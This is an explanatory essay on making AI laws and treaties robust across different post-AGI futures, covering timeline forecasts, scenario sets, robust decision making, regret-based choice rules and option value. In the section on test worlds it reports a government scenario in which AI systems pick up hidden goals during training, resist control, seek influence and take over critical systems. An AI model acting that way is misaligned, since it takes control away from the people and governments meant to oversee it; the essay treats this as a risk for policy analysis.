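# Designing AI policy commitments that hold up across very different post-AGI futures

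## What must a policy commitment survive?

A policy commitment is a law, treaty, institution or public pledge that its makers intend to bind later decisions, and that their successors can undo only with difficulty or loss. Governments and companies are now making such commitments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some will probably still be in force when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Nobody knows when that will happen, how fast AI will improve afterwards, or who will then hold power. A commitment is robust if it works acceptably in many of the plausible futures, even if it may not be the best option in any of them.

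Suppose that in 2026 a large country passes a law against publishing the weights of very large AI models, to keep dangerous tools away from criminals. Weights are the numbers in a model that are set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The law covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit for training compute, which is the computing power used to train a model.

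In one future, AI progress has stalled by 2035. The largest models are useful but unremarkable, and engineers can compress them to run on a phone. The law still forbids a university to publish a large model that no longer worries anyone, while a compressed model with much the same abilities may fall below the threshold. This is a nuisance, but the legislature can easily repeal the law. In another future, one company's closed models do most of the country's cognitive work. The same law now protects that company from open models, the only competition it might have had, and the legislators who would have to repeal it depend on the company for their own staff work.

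The law is hypothetical, but governments adopt nearly the same 10²⁶ threshold in three stories from *The future of AI*, a set of fictional futures published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations in July 2025. In one, a research collective strips the safeguards from an open model, and hackers use the altered versions for a wave of attacks. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of larger models, but the weights already released cannot be recalled. In both of the other stories, five American companies dominate the market in 2027, and the US government restricts open models above the threshold. In one of these, Europe requires publicly funded models to be open, and users keep a slightly inferior alternative to the American products. In the other, the restriction spreads abroad through cloud providers and the threat of tighter chip export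 controls, Europe runs out of alternatives, and American companies begin to suspend their services there. Knowing exactly who was dominant when the law passed would therefore not be enough to predict its effects.

### Ordinary policy and commitments

Most policy has to suit only the near future, because its makers can revise it later, when they will know more. An agency that issues guidance on AI in hiring can withdraw it next spring, and a finance ministry that sets a budget for AI safety research will set another a year later. A commitment gives up some of those chances to revise so that other people can rely on it. A rival government forgoes a programme of its own because it trusts a treaty, and a company with a permit builds a data centre because it expects the permit to stand. Neither would have reason to do so if the promise were easy to drop.

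A commitment can be hard to undo for legal, political or physical reasons. A constitutional clause may need a supermajority to amend, the recipients of a public fund can vote to keep it, and no government can recall a model once copies are all over the internet. The difficulty is a matter of degree, and the law is not a reliable guide to it. A law that any simple majority could repeal becomes a commitment in practice once an industry has organised itself around it. The extreme case is lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse, whether or not anyone intended it. Commitments should be tested more strictly than budgets because a bad budget does damage for a year or so, while a bad commitment that has locked in may destroy whatever value the rest of the future would have had without it.

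That test has to work under deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) distinguishes deep uncertainty from ordinary risk, since more data and better calculation can quantify only the latter. Formal methods exist for choosing under deep uncertainty, but all of them need a set of futures as input.

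### How far apart the forecasts are

AGI has no agreed threshold. RAND Europe (2025), in a joint paper with the Centre for Future Generations, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, define it as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. AI may meet these definitions years apart. The choice of definition also affects policy advice. In the RAND crisis exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants' recommendations depended partly on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

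The philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley and plan for it, but once they are in the mist they cannot say at which step they entered. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, he notes that a piece in *Nature* had already argued that the AI of early 2026 should count as AGI. Ord forecasts a higher bar, "transformative AI", which is roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives in 3 to 100 years and about a 20% chance that it arrives within five.

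Ord argues that the interval should be this wide because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. He adds that even the forecasters whom the public associates with a single year have wide distributions themselves. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for when AI will be as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and a 10% chance of a date beyond 2050. Ord divides that forecast by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. On these numbers, a lawmaker who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

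A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 expects AGI much later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI demandingly. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, said 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives unconditional chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though medians from separate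 questions do not combine exactly.

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the AI evaluator METR that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. From this they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

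These forecasts cannot be directly compared or averaged because they concern different events. The AI Futures Project's nearest milestone could occur inside one company's offices. Ord's requires a visible change in the pace of science, while the panel's requires AI to be better at every desk job at a competitive price. AI could pass the research milestone in 2027 and the panel's in the 2040s without any of the forecasters being badly wrong. The length of that gap depends partly on takeoff speed, which is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. That could take anywhere from months to decades.

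Still, forecasters with earlier dates have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. In the panel's own survey, for example, experts expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. So a date of 2050 probably deserves somewhat less weight, but it would be rash to dismiss it entirely, because many people remain sceptical. Mowshowitz (2026) covers them in a section of *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a round-up of reactions to the November forecasts.

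For anyone drafting a law, the speed of the revision may matter more than its direction. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the same forecasters' timelines "haven’t changed much". Even under the most aggressive of their models at the time, an acceleration as large as the one they inferred in November had less than a 4% chance. The two updates were twelve weeks apart, and few legislatures could get a bill through committee in that time. A commitment whose merits depend on a particular forecast may be out of date before it comes into force.

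### Three published sets of futures

Forecast dates for AGI don't describe the world that will follow, so several organisations have written scenarios that do. The three sets below are not predictions. The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations chose not to assign likelihoods to theirs, and RAND looked for the futures with the largest consequences, including improbable ones.

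The Government Office for Science built its five scenarios for 2030 from six uncertainties: AI's capability, how widely access to it is distributed, security, adoption, worker displacement and cooperation between states. Each scenario is scored from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The scores are relative, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows. Slow Burn causes less disruption than people expected, while in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at the frontier and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. People stay involved in the work in Augmented Growth, but in Transformation Economy they lose it and the profits flow overseas. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything from 2029. The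 scenarios assume no intervention by the UK government, so a department can add its own policy and see what changes.

The Centre for Future Generations uses two variables to describe its five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off). Progress may be gradual, or fast because AI automates AI research, and development may be centralised under one dominant actor or spread over several. Each scenario has two endings. The stories about the 10²⁶ threshold come from Plateau and Big AI.

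Pavel and colleagues describe eight possible worlds by combining centralised or decentralised AGI development with four geopolitical outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. "Cold War 2" has decentralised development and an emboldened China, while "The AGI Coup" has centralised development and leaves the United States and its rivals weaker. The researchers revised the set after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and warn that it may reflect those experts' blind spots. The set is also awkward for general use because its outcomes focus on the United States and its adversaries, while a treaty negotiator in Brazil or Kenya has other concerns.

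### Five test worlds

All three sets of scenarios include concentration of power, either as a variable or as part of a broader one. Two are organised by the speed or extent of progress. The third, RAND's set of eight worlds, varies who develops AGI but does not specify how fast progress is. Combining fast or slow takeoff with concentrated or distributed power gives four worlds, and a stall in progress adds a fifth.

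| Test world | Course of AI | Who holds power | Closest published scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Levels off short of AGI or not far past it | Varies | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Plateau |
| Slow and dispersed | Takes many years to go from human level to far beyond | Many companies and states | Augmented Growth |
| Slow and concentrated | The same | One actor or a tight group | Transformation Economy, Big AI |
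| Fast and dispersed | Takes months, or a year or two | Several rivals, none able to dominate | Arms Race |
| Fast and concentrated | The same | One actor | The Government Office for Science's Take-Off |

The matches are loose. For example, "one actor" simplifies the British Take-Off, in which the United States controls access to the leading systems and China is close behind.

A stall short of AGI belongs in the test, even though it is not strictly a post-AGI world, because a government that binds itself in expectation of AGI will have to live with that commitment if AGI never arrives, or if it arrives and progress then stops. One stall world is enough, where the other cases need two, because without a takeoff nobody can use runaway AI progress to gain a lead that others can never close.

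"Concentrated" here means that a lead perpetuates itself, so a company that is just six months ahead doesn't qualify. RAND calls the economic version "decisive economic advantage", where an early lead in AGI becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. The broader term is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. That actor may be a company, as in the story where American firms hold Europe's digital infrastructure to ransom, or a state, as in RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage", where China dominates.

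The AI systems themselves may also be the ones in control. In the British Take-Off scenario, the systems have picked up hidden goals during training, including resisting control and gaining influence, and by 2030 they have significant control over critical systems. The United States is officially in charge of that world, but a treaty that gave its government the power to inspect would, in practice, give that power to the AI systems advising and operating the government.

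For this reason, policymakers have to ask whether humans keep control in every world, and they can't infer the answer from a label such as "fast and concentrated". Even where power is dispersed, dozens of companies could compete fiercely using systems that none of them controls. Opinion differs on whether the question still matters much if AI progress stalls. The Centre for Future Generations, in an account of its method, treats alignment (getting AI systems to share their developers' goals) as a less critical concern where AI has not automated AI research. But the Government Office for Science lists rogue systems among the threats in Open Frontier, a future in which progress has slowed. The cautious course is to keep asking the question in a stall too, since doing so takes little effort.

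### Four questions to put to each world

We can now test a measure in each of the five worlds by asking the same four questions: does it do its job, does it do harm, can people still change it, and who controls it? The law on publishing weights shows why all four are necessary.

A rule against releasing the weights of models above a capability threshold is meant to keep dangerous tools from criminals. In a fast and dispersed world it probably fails, because developers in other countries publish what they like and a model below the threshold may soon be dangerous enough. A measure can also pass this test because it has become irrelevant. In a fast and concentrated world the rule succeeds completely, but only because the dominant actor would never have released its weights anyway.

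Whether a commitment does harm is a separate question, because a law can achieve its purpose and still leave people worse off. In the story of Europe's standoff with the American companies, the restriction on open models kept large ones out of circulation, but it also removed the alternatives that would have let European customers say no to those companies.

Whether people can change the measure depends on how fast AI advances and who holds power, as well as on the formal rules of repeal. A legislature that needs eighteen months to amend a statute effectively can't change it during a six-month takeoff. If AI advances slowly and power is concentrated, there is plenty of time, and the obstacle is the dominant company's interest in keeping the rule.

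The lever is the practical ability to enforce, waive or redirect the measure. In 2026 a regulator holds it, but it passes to whoever controls the regulator later. The power to decide who may publish a model is also the power to decide who may compete. Legislators usually design such powers on the assumption that the present office-holders, or people like them, will use them. That assumption is the one most likely to fail in the concentrated worlds, and if humans have lost control, no office-holder has the lever.

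The test can show in which worlds a measure fails and whether anyone could still repair it there, but the answers can't be soundly added up into a score. A simple count would give four out of five to a measure that does well in four worlds and causes irreversible harm in the fifth. How much the fifth world should count depends on how likely it is, which the parties dispute.

### What two axes leave out

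Arrival date is the largest omission. Takeoff speed describes what happens after AI reaches roughly human level, while the forecasts above mostly concern when it gets there. In Forethought's essay, Ord expects that if transformative AI comes in 2028, the leading companies and technologies will be much the same as today, and probably the American president too. By 2035, the leading companies may have failed in a crash, unemployment may be in double figures, and China may have invaded Taiwan, the West's main source of chips. Export controls meant to slow China down may have spurred it to build a better chip industry. A commitment made in 2026 would still be new in 2028, but by 2035 it would be an old law full of references to companies and chips that no longer matter.

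The Centre for Future Generations presents its scenarios on two axes but decided that two were too few to build them from. Its researchers started with 25 factors and cut them to nine, including safeguards against misuse, powerful open models, rivalry between the United States and China, and a binding safety agreement among at least 20 countries or regions. Treating each factor as a yes or a no gave 512 combinations, and the researchers discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. This method captures more detail, but the selection rests on many small judgements that readers cannot easily check. A set of five worlds is crude but small enough for a committee to keep in mind.

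The grid is too crude to capture some differences between futures. It leaves out cooperation, so it has no natural place for Diplomacy, the scenario in which frightened governments slow AI down together. It also leaves out how widely people use AI. The Government Office for Science points out that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if law, cost or distrust kept it out of most workplaces. A tax on AI's profits would then raise little, however fast the takeoff had been. The label "dispersed" is also ambiguous. If two superpowers each controlled all the AI within their own borders, power would be dispersed between states but concentrated inside them, so a treaty negotiator and a citizen of either country would classify that world differently.

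The two axes are also not independent. A fast takeoff makes concentration more likely, since a lead of a few months matters more when those months bring several years' progress. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence between the axes of their own grid, and add that policy can change where the world falls on them. Export controls on chips can reduce the number of actors able to build AGI. Restrictions on publishing model weights could do the same, because smaller developers use published weights to keep up. A commitment may therefore help bring about the world in which it performs worst, and testing it against five fixed futures will miss that unless someone also asks which future the commitment makes more likely.

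Finally, a commitment may have to survive several of these worlds in turn. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine its scenarios or move from one to another, and in its outlook for Slow Burn it warns that a long lull could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. The publication law could then be a minor nuisance for ten years, long enough for the regulator to lose its budget and best staff, before the law is really needed.

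## How can a policy be chosen when nobody agrees on the odds?

The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to calculate expected value. An analyst scores each policy in each possible world, weights each score by that world's probability, and chooses the policy with the highest total. This suits a car insurer, who can estimate probabilities from millions of past accidents. A legislature choosing an AI law would first have to agree on how likely a fast takeoff is, and the forecasters it could consult differ by more than a decade on when AGI will arrive. Opponents could also defeat the law by attacking the forecast without discussing the law's merits.

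Robust decision making (RDM), a method developed at the American think tank RAND, starts with the proposed policies. Analysts look for the conditions under which each one fails, and ask how probable those conditions are only near the end, if at all. People who disagree about the odds may still favour the same policy. If they don't, they at least learn which of their disagreements affect the choice of policy.

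### How the method works

The parties begin by listing the uncertainties they can't control, the policy levers they can, the measures by which they will judge success, and the relationships that connect all these, usually in the form of a computer model. For a law that licenses AI developers, the uncertainties might include takeoff speed and how easily developers can move abroad. The levers would include the compute threshold and the penalties. The measures might be accidents prevented, the cost to small companies and the market share of the largest one. Nobody has to combine these measures into a single number at this stage.

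Next, analysts test each candidate policy in many futures, often thousands. Each future is one combination of values for all the uncertainties, and each test shows what the policy would do if those assumptions were true. Nobody has to believe the assumptions, so the analysis can include both a sceptic's and an enthusiast's view of the world.

The analysts then use a statistical algorithm to look for a short description of the conditions that separate the runs in which a policy missed its goals from those in which it met them. For example, the licence might fail mainly where takeoff lasts less than a year and developers can easily relocate. This description is also a scenario, but unlike the published AI scenarios, it comes from testing a particular policy.

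Finally, the parties compare what they would gain and lose under each policy, try to fix the weaknesses, and test the revised policies against the futures again. The fix is often a rule that changes when some observable condition changes. They stop when they have a policy whose remaining failures they will accept, or when they run out of time and money.

### Planning for the Colorado River

One of the most extensive applications of RDM concerns the Colorado River, which supplies almost 40 million people in seven American states and irrigates about 5.5 million acres. Governments have promised its users more water than its average natural flow over the past century, which was about 16.4 million acre-feet (20 cubic kilometres) a year. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's major dams, began work on the *Colorado River Basin Water Supply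 and Demand Study* (2012), which looked for ways to close the gap between supply and demand up to 2060. RAND helped them apply RDM.

The team combined 1,959 possible sequences of streamflow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs were run, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the sequences came from historical records or reconstructions of the ancient climate, others from climate models. The Bureau's simulator then calculated how 12 reservoirs would change month by month. Two of the main tests were whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet, and whether the upper states sent at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream, averaged over ten years.

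Under existing management, the system failed in many futures. The analysts could describe one important group of failures with two conditions. The lower states were in trouble if the long-term average flow dropped below 15 million acre-feet and the flow also averaged below 13 million during an eight-year drought.

Stakeholders then assembled four packages of remedies. One emphasised reliability, another emphasised the environment, a third combined the two, and the fourth contained only the remedies they shared. Each year in the simulation, a manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the last five years of streamflow, and bought the next remedy on the list when the readings fell too low. Where supply was declining, the reliability and combined packages protected Lake Mead best, at a cost of $5.5–7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected it less well but cost $4.75–5.25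 billion a year.

In follow-up work, Evan Bloom of RAND compared strategies of this kind with two fixed plans, carrying on as before, which did badly in dry futures, and building everything at once, which was wasteful in wet ones. The adaptive strategies avoided both extremes, but they sometimes invested too little or too much, and none was best in every future. Bloom also estimated that if a severe decline in supply was about 30% likely, the basin would probably need something more drastic than any of the four packages, such as new pricing or water markets. The states still had to consider probability, but only to judge whether the chance of a severe decline was above or below 30%.

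The study also gave the states a short list of things to start on. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, report that urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination consistently improved the system. People could support these measures whether they expected a wet century or a dry one. But the study was not binding, and the Bureau of Reclamation says explicitly that the study does not decide how to resolve the imbalances. Ten years later, *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) still described the severity and length of the basin's drought as unexpected. Analysts had usefully identified long droughts as a danger, but that is much easier than getting seven states to use less water.

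### Three AI policies in five worlds

An invented example shows how the final choice might work for AI. A government is considering three policies: a permanent strict licence for developers of the largest models, waiting and passing no law for now, and a conditional licence whose requirements start light and tighten if certain danger signs appear. The scores in the table show how well things turn out for the public, with higher scores being better. The strict licence does worst in a stall, where it burdens an industry that was never very dangerous. Waiting does well in a stall but badly in a fast takeoff, when the government has no time to catch up.

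The number in brackets is the policy's regret, the gap between its score in that world and the score of the best available policy there. In a stall, for example, waiting scores highest at 90 and the strict licence scores 40, so the strict licence has a regret of 50.

| Policy | Stall | Slow and dispersed | Slow and concentrated | Fast and dispersed | Fast and concentrated | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
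| Strict licence | 40 (50) | 60 (15) | 60 (5) | 70 (0) | 80 (0) | 50 |
| Waiting | 90 (0) | 75 (0) | 45 (20) | 20 (50) | 10 (70) | 70 |
| Conditional licence | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 65 (0) | 65 (5) | 60 (20) | 20 |

The minimax regret rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the policy whose maximum regret is smallest, which here is the conditional licence. The licence is the outright best policy only in the slow and concentrated world, but it is never more than 20 points behind the best policy in any world.

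Maximin, an older rule, chooses the policy with the highest worst score. It also picks the conditional licence, whose worst score is 60. However, maximin would drop the licence for a policy that scored 61 in every world, even though the switch would gain only one point in the fast and concentrated world and lose 19 in a stall. Minimax regret would keep the licence, because the new policy would have a regret of 29 in a stall. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the climate and the economy, says maximin decisions are often too conservative.

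A minister might think that only two of the worlds are possible, the stall and the fast and concentrated world, and give the second a probability of p. The expected score of the strict licence is then 40(1 − p) + 80p, or 40 + 40p. For the conditional licence it is 80(1 − p) + 60p, or 80 − 20p. The two are equal when p is two-thirds. Above that, the minister should prefer the strict licence, even though the conditional one is still the minimax regret choice. Waiting has an expected score of 90 − 80p, so it is the best of the three only when p is below one-sixth.

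This calculation is useful even to people who can't agree on p. Two people who put it at 70% and 95% should both vote for the strict licence, and two who put it at 20% and 60% should both vote for the conditional one. But the two-thirds threshold holds only if the other three worlds are impossible. If the minister instead gives a stall 10%, each of the slow worlds 15%, the fast and dispersed world 20% and the fast and concentrated world 40%, the strict licence wins by 68 to 66, even though 40% is well below two-thirds.

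### What a fourth option does

Before the vote, someone proposes a crash programme to build AGI before anyone else. It scores 10, 20, 30 and 30 in the first four worlds and 120 in the last, the fast and concentrated one, where the government running the programme may become the dominant actor. The other policies' scores don't change, but the best score in the last world rises from 80 to 120, so every other policy has 40 more points of regret there.

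| Policy | Regret in a stall | Regret in the fast and concentrated world | Maximum regret across all five worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licence | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Waiting | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Conditional licence | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Crash programme | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The strict licence now has the lowest maximum regret. The government has switched to it because of a programme that it won't adopt and that doesn't change what either licence would do.

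A defender of the rule could reply that the government learned from the proposal that a much better result was possible in the fast and concentrated world. The conditional licence falls 60 points short of that result and the strict licence only 40. If the crash programme is a realistic possibility, this is a reason to care more about that world. But the licences still score 60 and 80 there. Lobbyists who wanted the strict licence could also exploit the rule by proposing the crash programme purely to change the comparison, and this would work even if nobody voted for the programme.

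Climate economists can sometimes make regret less dependent on which policies were proposed by calculating the best policy for each world. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the optimal policy under each of several competing climate-economy models and measures regret against that optimum. An extra proposal then changes little, because the benchmark already comes from a search over the policies the model allows. Nobody can calculate the optimal AI policy for a fast takeoff, so the benchmark there will come from whatever policies people happened to propose. A committee that uses minimax regret should at least remove each option in turn and see whether the winner changes. It should also check whether anyone could carry out the option that sets the benchmark.

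### Good enough in as many worlds as possible

Satisficing avoids this problem. The parties set a minimum acceptable score and choose the policy that reaches it in the most worlds. With a minimum of 60, the conditional licence passes in all five worlds, the strict licence in four, waiting in two and the crash programme in one. Adding or removing the crash programme doesn't change the other policies' results, because each policy is compared only with the minimum. RDM studies commonly use some version of this rule, so RDM doesn't depend on minimax regret.

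But somebody has to set the minimum, and the result can depend on where they set it. At 70, licences and waiting each pass in two worlds, so they tie. A government could justify 60 if it corresponded to something people care about, such as no mass-casualty accident and at least three competing developers. Without such a justification, whoever sets the minimum has a good deal of influence over the result.

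Satisficing also ignores how badly a policy fails. The strict licence scores 40 in a stall, 20 points below the minimum, but the rule would treat it the same way if it led to a permanent dictatorship there. The obvious fix is to add a second, lower limit that no policy may fall below in any world. This brings back some of maximin's caution, but only for outcomes the parties have agreed to treat as intolerable.

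One compromise is to count the worlds in which a policy's regret stays within some limit. Suppose the limit is 20 points. Before the crash programme is added, the conditional licence's largest regret is exactly 20, so it passes in all five worlds, while the strict licence passes in four. Afterwards, the conditional licence passes in four and the strict licence in three. Adding the programme still changes the counts, but it no longer reverses the choice.

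### The case for using probabilities anyway

Supporters of expected value reply that these rules only hide the probabilities. If the government removes the stall from the original table, the strict licence's maximum regret falls from 50 to 15 while the conditional licence's stays at 20, so the strict licence wins. Leaving the stall out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, but if it stays in, it can decide the result even when everyone thinks it has a 1% chance. Someone has to judge which worlds are likely enough to include, and readers of the final recommendation may never see that judgement.

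The same thing happens with thousands of computer-generated futures, because analysts have to decide how to sample them. Many give every value in a range the same weight and let each uncertainty vary independently. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* compares four ways of sampling future water conditions in part of the Colorado basin, where hundreds of users hold rights to limited water. It warns that sampling assumptions can affect which factors look important and which policies look robust. In the AI example, merely splitting the stall into two worlds, one before AGI and one just after it, would break the three-way tie that occurs when the minimum is 70. Waiting and the conditional licence would pass in three worlds out of six, and the strict licence would still pass in two.

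Extreme stakes cause trouble for both expected value and minimax regret. If the crash programme scored 1,000 in the fast and concentrated world, it would have the highest expected value even if that world had only about a 5% chance and the other four shared the rest equally. Many people would hesitate to stake a country on a 5% chance. Minimax regret is worse, because it would favour the crash programme at any score above 160, however small the chance. An expected-value calculation can at least discount an enormous score by a tiny probability. In practice, RDM reports catastrophes separately from ordinary costs and benefits, so that one guess about the value of the far future doesn't settle a dispute about licence fees. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh the catastrophes against the ordinary costs and benefits.

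The philosopher Toby Ord criticises a less formal kind of regret in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. He imagines writing a book that will take about five years to pay off, and feeling terrible when transformative AI arrives while the publisher is still typesetting it. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. That takes only about a fifth off the expected value of a slow project, which can easily have ten times the impact of a quick one. He argues that people who avoid slow projects so as not to feel like a "chump" are making a mistake.

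The interview's published summary describes this mistake as minimising regret when one should maximise impact, but in Ord's example minimax regret and maximising expected impact favour the same choice. Suppose the book is worth 10 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early, and the quick project is worth 1 either way. The book's maximum regret is 1 and the quick project's is 9, so minimax regret also favours the book. Ord is warning against regretting wasted effort while ignoring missed opportunities, whereas the formal rule counts both. The two methods would disagree if transformative AI within five years were 99% likely. The book would then have an expected value of only 0.1 and Ord should drop it, but minimax regret would still favour it.

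His advice to governments is closer to RDM. If experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within a year or in ten, he says, the town should prepare an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and also start earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes late, rather than pick the date it likes best. He thinks governments give far too little attention to the early dates.

Robert Lempert of RAND, one of RDM's main developers, argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems as complex as climate change. He wants people to choose actions that manage uncertainty, since they can't rely on science to remove it first. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he makes the political argument that predictions can undermine trust when both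 experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. He says a process that allows for several models and involves the people affected could repair the "fractured conversations" between experts, officials and the public.

The AI Futures Project sharply revised its forecasts between August and November, which supports the first half of this. There is less evidence for the second half. RDM's developers say its effects on real decisions still need a fuller evaluation, and letting every faction add its own futures may give them more to argue about.

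The two approaches can be combined. The 2026 climate study averages over uncertainties within each model, where it assigns probabilities, and uses minimax regret only between models, where it finds no strong consensus on the odds. An AI committee might likewise accept a probability that a licensing office will be short of staff, because governments have plenty of experience with staff shortages, but not one for a six-month takeoff. For takeoff speed, it could calculate the threshold at which its choice would change, as the minister did, and then ask whether any member has a defensible estimate on the other side of that threshold. If nobody does, the dispute about the exact odds doesn't affect the vote.

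### How far this has gone for AI

No one appears to have published a full RDM analysis that tests competing AI laws in a working simulation. Most existing work consists of proposals. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the methods to AI governance researchers. Its second article, on how they might apply the methods, suggests simulating governments, companies and users as separate agents that react to one another. It also sketches models of fairness rules and of existential risk, which it describes as very rough and preliminary. Another project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks, mapped the arguments about AI risk and planned to turn the map into a quantitative model, but the planned output was mainly probabilities.

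Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions without a simulation. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI has the features that make complex systems hard to predict, such as feedback loops and failures that spread from one network to another. By the time governments understand a system's effects, it may be too late to intervene. They therefore recommend early action, rules that respond to new information, and risk thresholds suited to systems that can fail suddenly. These principles are sensible, but a legislature can't use them to determine whether a conditional licence would do better than a strict one, or how much better.

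AI policy lacks a model of how policies and uncertainties produce outcomes. For the Colorado River, the Bureau of Reclamation already had a simulator of the reservoirs, and the physics of water flow does not depend on politics. For AI, an analyst would need to know how a licence affects the speed of research, how companies respond to it, and when a lead becomes permanent. Experts disagree about all of these. Some of the uncertain inputs, such as how concentrated power is, would also depend on the policy.

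A model can help compare policies even when it can't forecast outcomes. Lempert's chapter illustrates RDM with a study of carbon taxes and clean-technology subsidies, which faced a milder version of the same problem. The analysts used a model with 30 uncertain inputs and selected 1,611 futures that all fitted the record from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in their emissions by the middle of this century. That range was too wide for a forecast, but a combination of taxes and subsidies proved robust both by minimax regret and by the number of futures in which its regret was low. A model of AI would have a shorter record to fit. It could reproduce the growth in training compute since 2010, which Kolt and colleagues put at four to five times a year up to 2024, but there has been no past takeoff to check it against.

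*Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) finds that even in climate policy, where analysts have had models for decades, they often study uncertainty but rarely use the results directly to design robust policies. A government that wants to test an AI law this year will have to do most of the work by hand, using a few worlds and scores made up by its own staff. Its committee should spend most of its time searching for failures, which requires no scores. In the invented table, for example, the conditional licence gets 65 points in the slow and concentrated world on the assumption that the regulator still decides when the danger signs have appeared. If the dominant company supplies the regulator's data, the true score could be much lower, and the committee can discover this in an afternoon by asking who takes the measurements.

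## When is it better to wait?

In the invented table of AI policies, waiting was the best choice in a stall and the worst in a fast takeoff. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when it is better to wait, mostly in decisions about forests and factories. They found that keeping a choice open until more is known has a value of its own, called option value, but only under certain conditions.

### What an open choice is worth

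In the early 1970s, planners in Paris had to decide whether to run a ring road through public forests. If they waited, they could still build the road later, but they could not get the forests back after felling the trees. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) reached a similar result.

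Suppose that in the second decade from now, a road would certainly be worth 50, while the forest it would replace has a 40% chance of being worth 100 and a 60% chance of being worth nothing. The road's expected value is 50 and the forest's is 40. If planners wait ten years and find out what the forest is worth, they can keep it if it is worth 100 and build the road if it isn't, which gives an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. The option value of waiting is 70 − 50 = 20, so the planners should build at once only if having the road in the first decade is worth at least 20 more than having the forest.

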